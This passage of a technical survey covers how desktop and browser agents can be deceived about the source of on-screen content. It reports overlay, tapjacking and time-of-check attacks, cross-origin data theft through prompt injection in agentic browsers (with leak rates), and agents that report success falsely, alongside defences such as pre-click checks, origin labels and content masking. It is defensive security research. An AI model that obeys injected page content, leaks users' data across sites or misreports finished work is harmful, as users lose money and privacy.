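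The tools were due for release as an early preview. The first version supports only non-interactive sessions, so agents that need a desktop may have to wait for a later version. Microsoft also plans an option based on small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. A separate service, Windows 365 for Agents, already runs the agent on a cloud computer.

Windows also records everything that happens in an isolated session under the agent's identity, so an administrator can tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file. The record does not identify the origin of the content the agent sees.

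### Tactile's source labels

Some agent software already combines screenshots with other records of the screen. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, present an open-source tool that sits between a model and the desktop. It works best on macOS and has early support for Windows. When the model requests the state of an application, Tactile can do the following:

1. It reads the application's accessibility tree.
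2. It recognises text in the picture and records where each line is.
3. It marks parts of the picture that neither method covers, such as a video editor's timeline.
4. It converts all positions to the same coordinates and merges items that seem to describe the same thing.
5. It ranks the results and gives the model a short list of possible targets, while it saves the full record for later inspection.

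Each target's "source" label identifies the kind of evidence Tactile used: accessibility data, recognised text or the picture itself. If Tactile found the customer review by text recognition, the review would be labelled as recognised text, and the shop's own text could have the same label. The model also receives information about the active application, which is in effect one program label for the whole observation.

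Merging could hide a difference in origin. Tactile may combine a button from the accessibility tree with recognised text that overlaps it. If the utility's panel showed its own words over the browser's Buy button, Tactile might attach those words to the button. Tactile merges items only when they seem to describe the same target, which may prevent some of these errors. Liu and colleagues list overlapping windows among the causes of faulty text recognition.

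Tactile raised the coding agent Codex's success rate on a set of macOS tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was larger for applications with good accessibility data (45.2% to 55.3%) than for the others (27.8% to 33.3%).

A second comparison used 96 tasks and four agents. With Tactile, Codex went from 37 completed tasks to 48, while Goose went only from 40 to 42. The scores with Tactile are upper bounds because the researchers took the best result for each task from three settings. One of those settings didn't use Tactile, so these scores couldn't be lower than the scores without it. None of these tests involved an attacker.

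Apple and Microsoft already let software capture a single window, and Microsoft is testing separate desktops for agents. Apple also documents how to find each window's owner, position and opacity, but neither Tactile nor Anthropic's documented screenshot loop uses this information to label each part of the screen for the model. Neither Apple's nor Microsoft's frame metadata includes the owner of each region in a captured frame, or how much each source contributed to a blended pixel.

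Tactile's published timings give some idea of how much time a fuller record would take. In one recorded task, scheduling a Zoom meeting, reading the accessibility tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, and the open date picker produced 468 elements. A display that refreshes 60 times a second shows between 14 and 51 frames in that time, so a banner could appear or a window could move before the agent finishes reading.

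## Detecting overlays and screen changes before a click

Even if an agent knew who owned every window in its screenshot, that record would describe only the moment of the screenshot. Before the agent clicked, the utility on the example screen could slide its panel over the Buy button. Software that guards the click must check whether anything lies over the target and whether the screen has changed since the agent read it. Android has had overlay checks since version 2, mostly for human users. Sudden changes are a bigger problem for agents than for people, who keep watching the screen while reaching for a button.

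### Touches that pass through an overlay

Tapjacking tricks someone into tapping a control they did not mean to tap, usually by hiding it under an overlay. Clickjacking is the same trick on web pages. Android's developer documentation distinguishes full occlusion, in which the overlay covers the point the user touches, from partial occlusion, in which it leaves that point clear. A partial overlay can still do harm, for example by hiding the amount above a Confirm button.

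Android tells an app that receives a touch whether another window is covering the app. According to Codename One, a maker of app development tools, Android marks the touch as fully obscured if another window covers the touched point, and as partially obscured if another window covers any part of the app. Guardsquare's *Obscure touch detection* dates the fully obscured mark to Android 2 and the partially obscured mark to Android 10. An app can have Android discard fully obscured touches, but it needs its own code to reject partially obscured ones. Ordinary parts of the system's interface can trigger the partially obscured mark, and Android Developers' *Tapjacking* warns that rejecting those touches can interfere with harmless apps.

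The filter for fully obscured touches is off by default, as *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019) points out, so for years the protection depended on each app's developer. Since Android 12, the system has by default blocked touches that pass through another app's window, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. It makes exceptions for trusted windows, completely transparent windows, and translucent windows with a combined opacity of 0.8 or less from apps that have permission to draw over others.

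The utility's panel, at 30% opacity, is well under this limit, so a tap on the Buy button would go through it to the shop. If Android combines opacities as a compositor does, two overlapping panels at 60% opacity would hide 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of what is beneath them, so Android would block the tap.

The new default broke some legitimate overlay apps. Rufino reports in the Android code change *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* that the problem was more widespread than expected. Android now lowers the opacity of such windows to the limit so that touches can still pass through. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of the code, the app loses 0.2 of opacity. At the limit, a white panel over black text on a white page would leave the text pale grey, with a brightness of 204 against a background of 255. A person could probably read it, but a model working from a shrunken screenshot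 might not be able to.

When Android blocks a touch, it logs the name of the obscuring app for developers. This entry is a program label for a single point on the screen. An agent that could read the log would learn which app was in the way, but only after its tap had failed.

Android 12 also lets an app hide other apps' overlays while a sensitive screen is open. It closed an older way to cover other apps, which used toasts, the brief messages that apps show near the edge of the screen. Android 11 had stopped apps from launching custom toasts in the background, but an app could still queue many of them while it was open, and they would keep appearing after the user left.

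### Overlays that take the touch themselves

A touch filter can inspect only the touches that reach the protected app. *Scan-and-Pay* describes an attack that sends the user's money to the attacker's wallet. The attack's overlay receives the touches itself, so the payment app underneath has nothing to filter. Guardsquare lists opaque overlays among the cases that the obscured-touch marks miss.

If the utility drew an opaque Buy button over the real one, the shop's page would never receive the click, so it could not raise an alarm. Window attribution would help here, because a lookup of the window under the pointer would return the utility instead of the browser.

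Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, in *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), argued that users and security researchers had both underestimated two Android permissions, one for drawing over other apps and one for accessibility services. According to the abstract of their Black Hat talk, *CLOAK and DAGGER* (2017), earlier attacks used one permission at a time and had trouble timing the overlay, could not respond properly to the user or were visible. An app with both permissions could control what the user saw and respond to what the user did, allowing it to capture passwords and obtain every other permission. A 2017 summary of *Cloak and dagger* quotes the researchers as saying that the flaws were "still unaddressed" after they told Google, because they were part of Android's design.

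Android 16 restricts the accessibility half of this combination. Manuel and Clifford (2025), in *Enhancing Android security*, describe a setting that marks part of an app as sensitive. Other apps with accessibility access can then read or operate that part only if they have declared themselves accessibility tools. Google Play rejects apps that falsely declare this. Apps that already filter obscured touches get the new protection automatically.

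Google recommends these settings for login pages and payment screens, where a phone agent would most need supervision. An agent that uses accessibility services but is not a tool for disabled people could not press a Buy button protected this way. Android would block it as it blocks malware, even if the user had asked for the purchase. Some users would welcome that for payments, since they would have to complete the last step themselves.

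### An invisible app on top

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the overlay defences that needs no permissions. A hostile app opens another app and uses the animation between them to keep the new one transparent. In the demonstration described by TU Wien Informatics, a user tapping insects in a game is actually operating an invisible browser.

Overlay checks miss this because nothing covers the browser. It is the top window and receives the touch directly, but the user can't see it.

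Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable to the attack, but found none that used it. In a test with 20 people, every participant failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The sample was small, but the result suggests that watching the screen continuously gives little protection against it.

Browser makers responded first; according to the *TapTrap* repository, the flaw affected Chrome on Android before version 135 and Firefox before version 136. heise online's *GrapheneOS releases Android 16 in the stable channel* reports that GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fixed it in July 2025, while Google planned a later fix. The researchers proposed that Android block touches while a new app is still nearly transparent. They had also found that animations could run for six seconds instead of the intended three,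 and Google declined to fix this, according to ScienceBlog.

If an almost transparent browser window covered a game, an agent's screenshot would show the game, but the agent's tap would go to the browser. Inspecting the screenshot could not reveal the browser window, but a record of windows that included their opacity, like the one macOS keeps, presumably would.

### The seconds between looking and clicking

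Programmers call the second problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For an agent, the check is the screenshot and the use is the click. Most of the time between them is the time the model takes to respond.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten ordinary desktop tasks in Ubuntu Linux. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu cites a similar range for Android agents, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. A new window can appear in tens of milliseconds.

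Xu then tested what a hostile program could do in that time. The program ran under the user's own account, without administrator rights, and changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The table shows how often the agent's click went to the attacker:

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
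| A hidden window appears over the target | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent element covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Qwen missed the hostile window because it clicked slightly below the point that Xu had chosen for Claude, so its 0% does not show that it is safer. Xu expects that an attacker who knew where Qwen tends to click would move the window there.

Unlike the pop-ups in earlier studies, these attacks don't have to persuade the model of anything. The model sees a genuine page, chooses the right button and reports clicking it, so training it to resist injected instructions would make no difference.

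Two smaller overlays, a banner in the corner and a dialog in the centre, redirected no clicks. An attempt to cover the icons in Ubuntu's dock also failed, because the compositor always draws the dock above ordinary windows. Solaris protects its label stripe in much the same way.

### A second look before the click

Xu's defence takes a fresh screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if any of three checks fails:

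1. **The area around the click.** The software compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels in the two screenshots, using a similarity score on which identical images get 1. It stops if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes scored above 0.97, while the full-screen window scored 0.632 and the raised window 0.540.
2. **The rest of the screen.** It counts the pixels whose brightness has changed noticeably and stops if they exceed 0.2% of the total.
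3. **The window list.** It looks for new windows with titles that contain words such as "security" or "warning".

No single check caught everything:

| Attack | Area around the click | Rest of the screen | Window list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Central dialog | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Full-screen window | Caught in 67% of trials | Caught | Not reported |
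| Raised window | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Transparent page element | Missed | Missed, apart from one chance alarm | Missed |

Together, the checks stopped all 180 overlay and raised-window attacks when Claude was the agent. With Qwen, one full-screen attack in 45 got past them because the window closed before the second screenshot. The checks added less than 100 milliseconds to each click, including about 50 milliseconds for the second screenshot.

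The window list check performed worst. It missed the raised window because that window was already on the list, hidden, before the first screenshot. Searching titles for alarming words is also a weak test, since a hostile program can use an ordinary title.

A more basic problem is that the window list can omit content that is on screen. GNOME, the desktop environment in these tests, has its compositor draw notification banners directly, and Xu reports that the banners appear in screenshots but not in the window list. On such a desktop, software that relied on the list would misattribute the chat banner even if it fetched the list and the screenshot at the same moment. Comparing the pixels would show that something had appeared but would not identify its source.

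The pixel checks can also miss changes. On the 1920 by 1080 screen in these tests, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, roughly a 64 by 64 pixel square. A program could change a digit in a price without changing that many pixels. If the price were more than 80 pixels from the click, the first check would miss the change too.

The second screenshot also leaves a short gap before the click. If a program changed the screen at a random moment in a 6.51-second interval, the change would fall in the last tenth of a second about 1.5% of the time. Xu notes that removing the gap completely would require freezing the whole operating system. Android avoids this problem by marking obscured touches as it delivers them.

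### Transparent elements inside a page

A compositor's record would not reveal the transparent page element, because that element is part of the browser's own window. The browser has the information needed to detect it, since it must determine which element receives each click, visible or not. Xu proposes a fourth check that would compare the page's DOM before the click, but did not build it.

*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) describes CommitJIT, software that wraps an agent and checks its important actions. In a browser, one check tests whether another element covers the pointer's target, including inside nested frames. In 80 browser tests with injected overlays, the part of the software that includes this check raised task completion from 45% to 90%. Abrich founded the company that develops the software and sells services based on it, so independent tests would be useful.

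Checks inside the browser can find a hidden element in the shop's page but not another program's window on top of the browser. Xu's approach has the opposite weakness, so an agent that uses the whole desktop needs both kinds of check.

### When the agent means to click something else

A click can also go wrong on a screen that nobody has covered or changed. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. In their version, an agent clicks a different element from the intended one. They identify three causes: the model gets the element's position wrong, compromised agent software alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click.

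A demonstration of the second cause swapped the images of two buttons on a security dashboard. Clicking where the harmless button seemed to be opened the dialog for resetting credentials. No model took part, so the demonstration showed only that the coordinates a deceived model would choose led to the wrong button.

Liu and colleagues place their defence outside the agent. One check compares the part of the screenshot around the click with stored pictures of permitted and forbidden controls. A second check compares the agent's stated reason for the click with stored examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. In the basic design, either check can block the click.

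The test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks per screenshot. The best combination blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. It took about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor.

The picture check fails when a button looks the same for good and bad purposes. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", it caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the check on the agent's reasons caught all of them. But in those scenarios the agent stated the danger openly, for example by saying that it was sending stolen keys. An agent that had believed a false story from a web page might describe the same action as routine.

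In another test, based on 13 scenarios from a safety benchmark, the defence blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven harmful actions was a real mismatch between intention and target, and the defence caught the other six because the button looked dangerous. The two false alarms were a legitimate email and a deletion the user had asked for, and Liu and colleagues concede that no check on a single click could avoid them.

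The defence needs stored examples from the setting where it will be used. With examples from a different benchmark, it rejected every safe instruction. Xu adds that the defence checks whether the agent understood the screenshot, not whether the screen has changed since.

### How false alarms add up

A check that wrongly stops one click in twenty may sound acceptable, but an agent clicks many times in a task. Abrich gives the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps as

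P = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ,

where ε is the false-alarm rate per step and the errors are independent. With ε = 0.05 and T = 25, P is 72.3%. At the 11.2% rate of Liu and colleagues' defence, it would be about 95%.

Xu had no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but a check that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would still produce 30 clean trials about one time in five. Xu's desktop also changed unusually little during the trials. An animated advertisement on the shop page could easily change more than 0.2% of the screen and prevent the agent from ever clicking Buy.

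Abrich addresses this by checking only the few steps that change something lasting, such as submitting a form. With three such steps and the same 5% rate, the chance of a false alarm falls to 14.3%. A shopping agent would check before making a purchase, but not before every scroll or menu click.

Abrich tested both approaches on recordings of 120 desktop tasks. The agent had completed 63 correctly and failed the other 57 without reporting it. A vision model that judged every step stopped all 120 runs. A smaller model, adjusted for the look of each program, judged only the important steps. It stopped 11 of the 63 correct runs but caught just 15 of the 57 failures.

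Remote desktops are harder to check because video compression alters pixels even when the content on the screen hasn't changed. In 105 runs on Windows over a remote connection, the checks prevented every save to the wrong record but also stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Thirteen of these false stops came from text cursors or a picture that was still sharpening, and ten came from shifts of one or two pixels. An agent on separate hardware, like Bigham's device, might have less trouble because it receives its picture over a cable.

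### Failures that leave no visible trace

Even a perfect comparison of screenshots can show only what is on the screen. Abrich proves a simple version of this. If the outcome depends on something off the screen, such as a closed mail folder or a settings file, one screenshot gives no information about it beyond what the visible state already implies. A single-screenshot check on the 120 recordings scored 0.523, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

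Comparing the first and last screenshots raised the score to 0.79 in 160 runs with four programs that the model had not been trained on. With some adjustment for each program, this method caught 52.1% of the failures and wrongly stopped 6.9% of the good runs. Abrich attributes most of the remaining failures to files, mail folders and settings that never appeared on the screen.

An agent can guard against false reports of success by checking the result elsewhere, for example by reopening the saved record or querying the database. In 52 runs (26 healthcare administration tasks, each with two models), CommitJIT cut false reports of success from 61.5% of runs to 1.9%. But it stopped to ask for help so often that the share of runs completed and confirmed without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%.

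Abrich has also withdrawn an earlier claim. In the first version of the paper, ordinary agents often saved a record twice after a crash, and CommitJIT seemed to prevent this. But those agents had received only a page's buttons and links, without its text. When all the agents could read the page, none created a duplicate in 32 runs. Some apparent errors of judgement may therefore be due to missing information.

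### Changes with an owner, and content that belongs

Detection and attribution work better together. A pixel comparison can show that part of the screen has changed, but it can't distinguish a clock from a hostile window. Information about which app owns each window can. Android already uses ownership by default, blocking touches that pass through another app's window but allowing those that pass through an app's own overlays or trusted windows. With similar information, a desktop agent could ignore a change from the clock and stop for one from the utility. The agent can also use detection to recognize when a label attached to its last screenshot may be out of date.

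Detecting overlays and screen changes doesn't help with the customer review on the example screen. The review is where the shop meant to put it, nothing covers it, and it is the same in both screenshots. If it contains an instruction to buy a different product, every check described here can pass and the agent can still click a genuine Buy button for the wrong product.

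## Labels by web origin in browser agents

One label per window is too coarse for a page with frames from several sites, such as the shop page with its advertisement. Browsers already track which site each frame belongs to, because they have to protect other sites from hostile ones.

### The same-origin policy and site isolation

The same-origin policy prevents code from one web origin from reading or changing another origin's content. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match, as Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). The shop's page on shop.example therefore has a different origin from a page on www.shop.example or one on shop.example that uses port 8080.

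The same-origin policy lets a shop show an advertiser's frame on its page without letting the advertiser's code read the customer's address from the surrounding page. The policy restricts only code, so a user can still copy an address from one site and paste it into another.

Site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes, strengthens this boundary. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, an attacker who takes over the process that draws one page should still be unable to read the text or pixels of another site's frames. This is one reason Chrome combines the parts of a tab outside the processes that draw pages. A screenshot of the tab gives an agent the combined image, which the browser withholds from every website.

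### An agent as a channel between sites

An agent that reads the whole page can copy text from one frame into another, even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested this with BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. They embedded a page with private information, such as an email inbox, in a page from another origin. They asked the agent to do something like summarize the whole page in a text box on the outer page. In every run, with each of three models, the agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page.

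The request made such leaks likely, since a summary of the whole page naturally includes the frame. The researchers saw none when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an attack.

Other browser protections also assume a person is in control. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives the example of the address bar, which shows a page's origin to a user who may not be looking while an agent works. It also quotes the browser maker Brave, which called the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions in a page.

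Attackers can also target the connection between a page and the agent. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. They assumed the attacker already controlled the process that draws a hostile page. In all nine products, that process could send the agent forged instructions that appeared to come from the user, because the software did not check their source. The attacker could then use the agent to reach other sites. Chrome fixed a related flaw in version 148. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8568* (2026), weak enforcement in Chrome's AI features let an attacker who controlled a page's process bypass site isolation.

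### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

On 8 December 2025, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described a design that applies origin labels before content reaches the model. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists, which it calls Agent Origin Sets:

- **Read-only origins.** The model may receive their content.
- **Read-writable origins.** The agent may also click and type there.

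Suppose the user asks the agent to check a review site before it buys from the shop. The review site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. The user's webmail, open in another tab, would be on neither list, so even a hijacked agent could not read it or send messages from it. However, the lists do not separate read-writable sites from each other, so data could still pass between them.

In Chrome, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new origin but cannot add it to a list. Chrome keeps web content away from the gating function, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. But the page can still influence the planning model, which may then propose the attacker's site. The protection depends on how well the gating function judges whether an origin is relevant.

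The model receives a frame's content only if the frame's origin is on a list. On the example screen, the agent would see the shop's page without the advertisement. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because a hijacked model could hide private data in an address.

Parker acknowledges that Chrome's first version was simpler and "just tracks the read-writeable set". Parker's reason is that Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks. Parker doesn't explain how this version handled reading. If it used one list for both reading and acting, the agent could act on every site it could read. If the list restricted only actions, the model could still read the advertisement.

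### Changes since December 2025

In January 2026, Bawa promised more details as Google released these protections (*Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, 2026). Chrome's agent, auto browse, launched on 28 January, according to Bloomberg (*Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). By April, the security team was adjusting the protections based on real use, Bawa reported (*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, 2026). In August, Berschadski repeated that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not say whether Chrome now kept a separate read-only list (*Future Mode Part 2*, 2026).

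A source file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, declares a setting for removing frames from the agent's screenshots. Another setting makes Chrome confirm each new origin before the agent goes there. In a "dark launch" mode, Chrome asks a server to validate the new origin but only logs the answer. The file is evidence that Google has worked on hiding frames, but it doesn't show which settings are on by default, so users may not have the protection.

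### Tests of seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the latest stable macOS versions of seven agentic browsers by hand in late January and early February 2026.

Their test pages described a fictional person called Alice. The outer page stated that Alice liked cats, and a frame from another domain stated that Alice liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked, and an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame. If an agent failed, they tried at least three times in new chats, and counted it as able to read the frame if it succeeded once.

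They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages:

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch modes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse |
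| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The agents that did not read cross-origin frames did not read same-origin frames either, so they were stricter than the same-origin policy. In Firefox this was clearly by design, because the model received only the outer page's text, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Copilot in Edge was inconsistent, because it read no frames but was the only agent to read tabs from other origins freely.

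In a frame from the page's own origin, Claude for Chrome read text that the user would have had to scroll to see, but it did not do so in a frame from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner infer that it received the other origin's frame only in a screenshot. If they are right, the screenshot gave the agent content that its tool for reading page text had left out, and a defence that filters only the text would miss that content.

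Chat memory can also lose the source of content. When the researchers named two tabs in a conversation with ChatGPT, it did not reliably match content to the right tab. They point out that a fake bank page could leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, and the agent might later give that number to the user as the bank's own.

### Stealing data through the agent

An attacker can steal another site's data through an agent only if the agent can read that site's content, can send data to the attacker, and follows the attacker's injected instructions. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode met all three conditions. In one demonstration, a hostile page obtained text from a frame from another origin. In a second, a hostile frame obtained text from the page that embedded it.

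The hostile frame is a more realistic threat than a hostile page that frames another site, because many sites refuse to be framed by other sites and browsers restrict the use of login cookies in such frames. But a hostile advertisement could appear on a page where the customer is already logged in. On the example screen, it could try to obtain the customer's delivery address from the shop's page.

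Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read frames from other origins and act on pages, so the only thing missing for the theft was a working prompt injection. The researchers tried simple injections, which the models refused to follow, and did not try to develop stronger ones. Protection against the theft in these three agents therefore depended on the model's resistance to injection.

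Wang and colleagues later found injections that worked on Comet. In their tests, the agent first handled private information on one page and then visited a hostile page from another origin. They tried 50 combinations of page types three times each. Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the targeted data in all 30 runs that ended on an imitation of Google Forms. ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked it in 99 of its 150 runs. These attacks relied on the agent's memory of the earlier page rather than on a frame, but they show that a model's refusal of a simple injection was weak protection.

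Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. They describe the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox as not having replied, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's April 2026 question-and-answer page lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied.

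The demonstration used a simplified injection, as OpenAI pointed out. But the same-origin policy is supposed to hold whatever a hostile page contains, so a boundary that fails whenever an injection succeeds is much weaker than that policy. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The later page advises caution instead, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages.

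### Chrome's stated design and the test results

Parker wrote in December that Chrome would not show the model frames unrelated to the task. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini did read a frame from another origin. There are several possible explanations:

- **The version.** Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it may not have restricted reading at all. Auto browse also launched around the time of the tests.
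- **The mode.** Gemini could answer questions about an open page without auto browse, and Parker's design lets the model use pages that the user has shared. The paper doesn't state which mode the researchers used for the frame test, although it names auto browse when it lists the agents that met the conditions for theft.
- **The question.** The user asked which animals Alice liked, and the frame contained part of the answer. A gating function could reasonably have judged it relevant.

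The result therefore shows that Chrome users at the time could not count on the browser to withhold frames from other origins, but not that the full design fails. A better test of the design would be to give auto browse a task on a page containing an unrelated frame, such as an advertisement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that Google has not made clear how Chrome judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

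### Labels that follow the data

Chrome's lists restrict which sites the agent can use, but do not record where each piece of information came from. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a system that does this, called SOPGuard:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
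2. When the model produces something new from stored text, such as a summary, the result inherits the origins of the text it used.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's origin.
4. If any of them differ, it stops and asks the user.

Working out which stored text the model used is the hard part. SOPGuard asks the model, because labeling every result with all the origins visited so far would constantly raise false alarms. The accuracy score is the number of origins that the true and predicted sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. If a summary used text from a bank and a shop but the model named only the shop, the score would be 1/2. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins.

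Even a rare mistake can matter, because if the bank's label is missing when the agent types into the shop's page, SOPGuard will let the bank's data through.

SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in the researchers' benchmark and did not measurably affect how well the agent completed tasks, though tasks took 2% to 6% longer. Attacks designed to make the model name the wrong origins succeeded slightly more often than ordinary ones, but the automated versions needed many more attempts.

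### A hostile review on an honest shop

Origin labels can't separate content within one site. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on imitation websites. In one scenario, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to put the user's recovery email address in their public profile. The address and the profile had the same origin, so SOPGuard did not request approval, and the address leaked in all 25 runs.

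These tests assumed that the model would obey any hostile instruction that reached it. Once the instruction reached the model, the test software carried out the attacker's chosen actions itself, so the result measures SOPGuard's checks and not how often a model would obey. Of all 56 attacks, 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

Origin labels can also interrupt harmless work. In another task, the agent had to take a product listed on a discount site and look it up on a shopping search engine. Only the product's name had to move between the two sites, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

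Parker names user reviews as a source of prompt injection, but Agent Origin Sets can't block a review that appears on a site the agent needs. To buy anything, the agent must be able to read and act on the shop's page, and a customer review on that page has the shop's origin. If the review leads the agent to buy a different product from the same shop, no data crosses an origin boundary and every origin check passes.

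## Labels for regions inside a page or application

Software has to label regions within a page to tell the customer review from the shop's own text. The review, the price and the Buy button usually each have their own element in the browser's DOM. Several research systems from 2026 use such elements, or their counterparts in the accessibility tree, to work out which parts of the screen outsiders can write to. Most of them then mask those parts, covering them before the screenshot reaches the model that chooses actions.

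### What counts as untrusted

The systems classify content by different criteria. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) counts content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it. This includes reviews and material the owner has taken from elsewhere, such as third-party listings. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) distinguishes four sources: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. SA-CUA, the system by Seip and colleagues, uses the test described earlier of whether anyone but the site's operator can change what a region displays.

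These differences affect even a product's name. Nikolić and colleagues treat a shop's official product listings as trusted, but Choudhary and colleagues mask product names, images and descriptions in their test shop. If the example screen were masked in a similar way, the agent would see the Buy button but not the product's name.

Seip and colleagues ask about influence rather than whether content could carry an instruction, because the latter depends on the platform. GitHub, for example, offers eight fixed emoji reactions, while GitLab also accepts custom ones that an attacker could manipulate.

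SA-CUA has a separate shortcut for harmless content, which can reveal an element if its whole text matches one of 24 fixed patterns, such as a price, a date or a rating. The element stays hidden if the shortcut would also reveal others in the same row or column, because several short pieces could together form a sentence.

### Labels from the site's owner

Site owners know which parts of their pages show other people's text. In the main version of Untrusted Content Masking, the owner marks each of these elements with an attribute and a readable name, such as "merchant-name". A script then replaces the element's content with a box showing that name and a number. It also watches for marked elements that the page adds later.

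Labeling a site's untrusted regions takes little work. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to cover these regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. A CSS selector is a pattern that matches page elements by their tag, class or other attributes, so a single selector can cover every review in an online shop.

Google (2026) recommends a related label to developers who use WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents. If a tool returns user-generated or external content, the developer should consider adding an "untrustedContentHint". The hint applies to the tool's output, so it would not help an agent that reads the same content in a screenshot.

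Owners may also have reasons to label their pages dishonestly. One participant in a W3C discussion gave the example of a publisher that does not want machines to crawl its site, and so would want to mark all its content as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted (*12 agentic browsing sec minutes*, 2025). The participant saw no way around this because the incentives "don't align".

Nikolić and colleagues assume that a site's owner is honest. They argue that 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations, receive half of all internet traffic, and suggest that the browser or the user keep a list of trusted sites. Such a list may exclude outright fraud, but an established publisher could still mislabel its advertisements.

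### Rules written by hand

The agent's developer can write the rules instead. Choudhary and colleagues did this for the four websites in their tests of Secure-CUA. Each rule pairs a CSS selector with a trust label:

| Website | Entries in the rule file | Some of the content the rules mask |
|---|---|---|
| Postmill, a forum | 18 | Posts, comments, user biographies |
| Shop | 24 | Product details and reviews, including product details repeated in carts and orders |
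| GitLab, a site for software projects | 66 | Issues, commit messages, branch and file names |
| Administration pages of the shop | 123 | Customer names and addresses, search terms, newsletter subscribers |

The administration pages need the most rules because text from customers appears in so many places on them. For example, a search term typed by a stranger may appear in a report that only the shop's staff can open.

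Nikolić and colleagues covered GitLab with at most 30 selectors, less than half the number of entries that Choudhary and colleagues used. The two teams may have differed in how finely they divided the pages or in which content they trusted, but one of them may also have missed something. Choudhary and colleagues assume that their labels include everything an attacker can write, but they did not measure whether they do.

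### Rules inferred from a page without its text

A model could write the rules for sites that nobody has labelled, but if it read the page's text, an injection there could cause it to label the attacker's text as trusted. Nikolić and colleagues therefore remove the text before the model reads the page, but keep the tags, class names and nesting. For example, they replace a job advertisement's title that contains an injection with a placeholder that records only the title's length, 79 characters.

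Claude Sonnet 4.5 received these stripped pages with a short description of each site, and returned selectors for the untrusted parts. The researchers ran three rounds, asking in the later ones what the model had missed. They then compared the result with their own labels, counting types of element (a tag with a particular class) instead of individual elements:

| Site | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Marked only by people |
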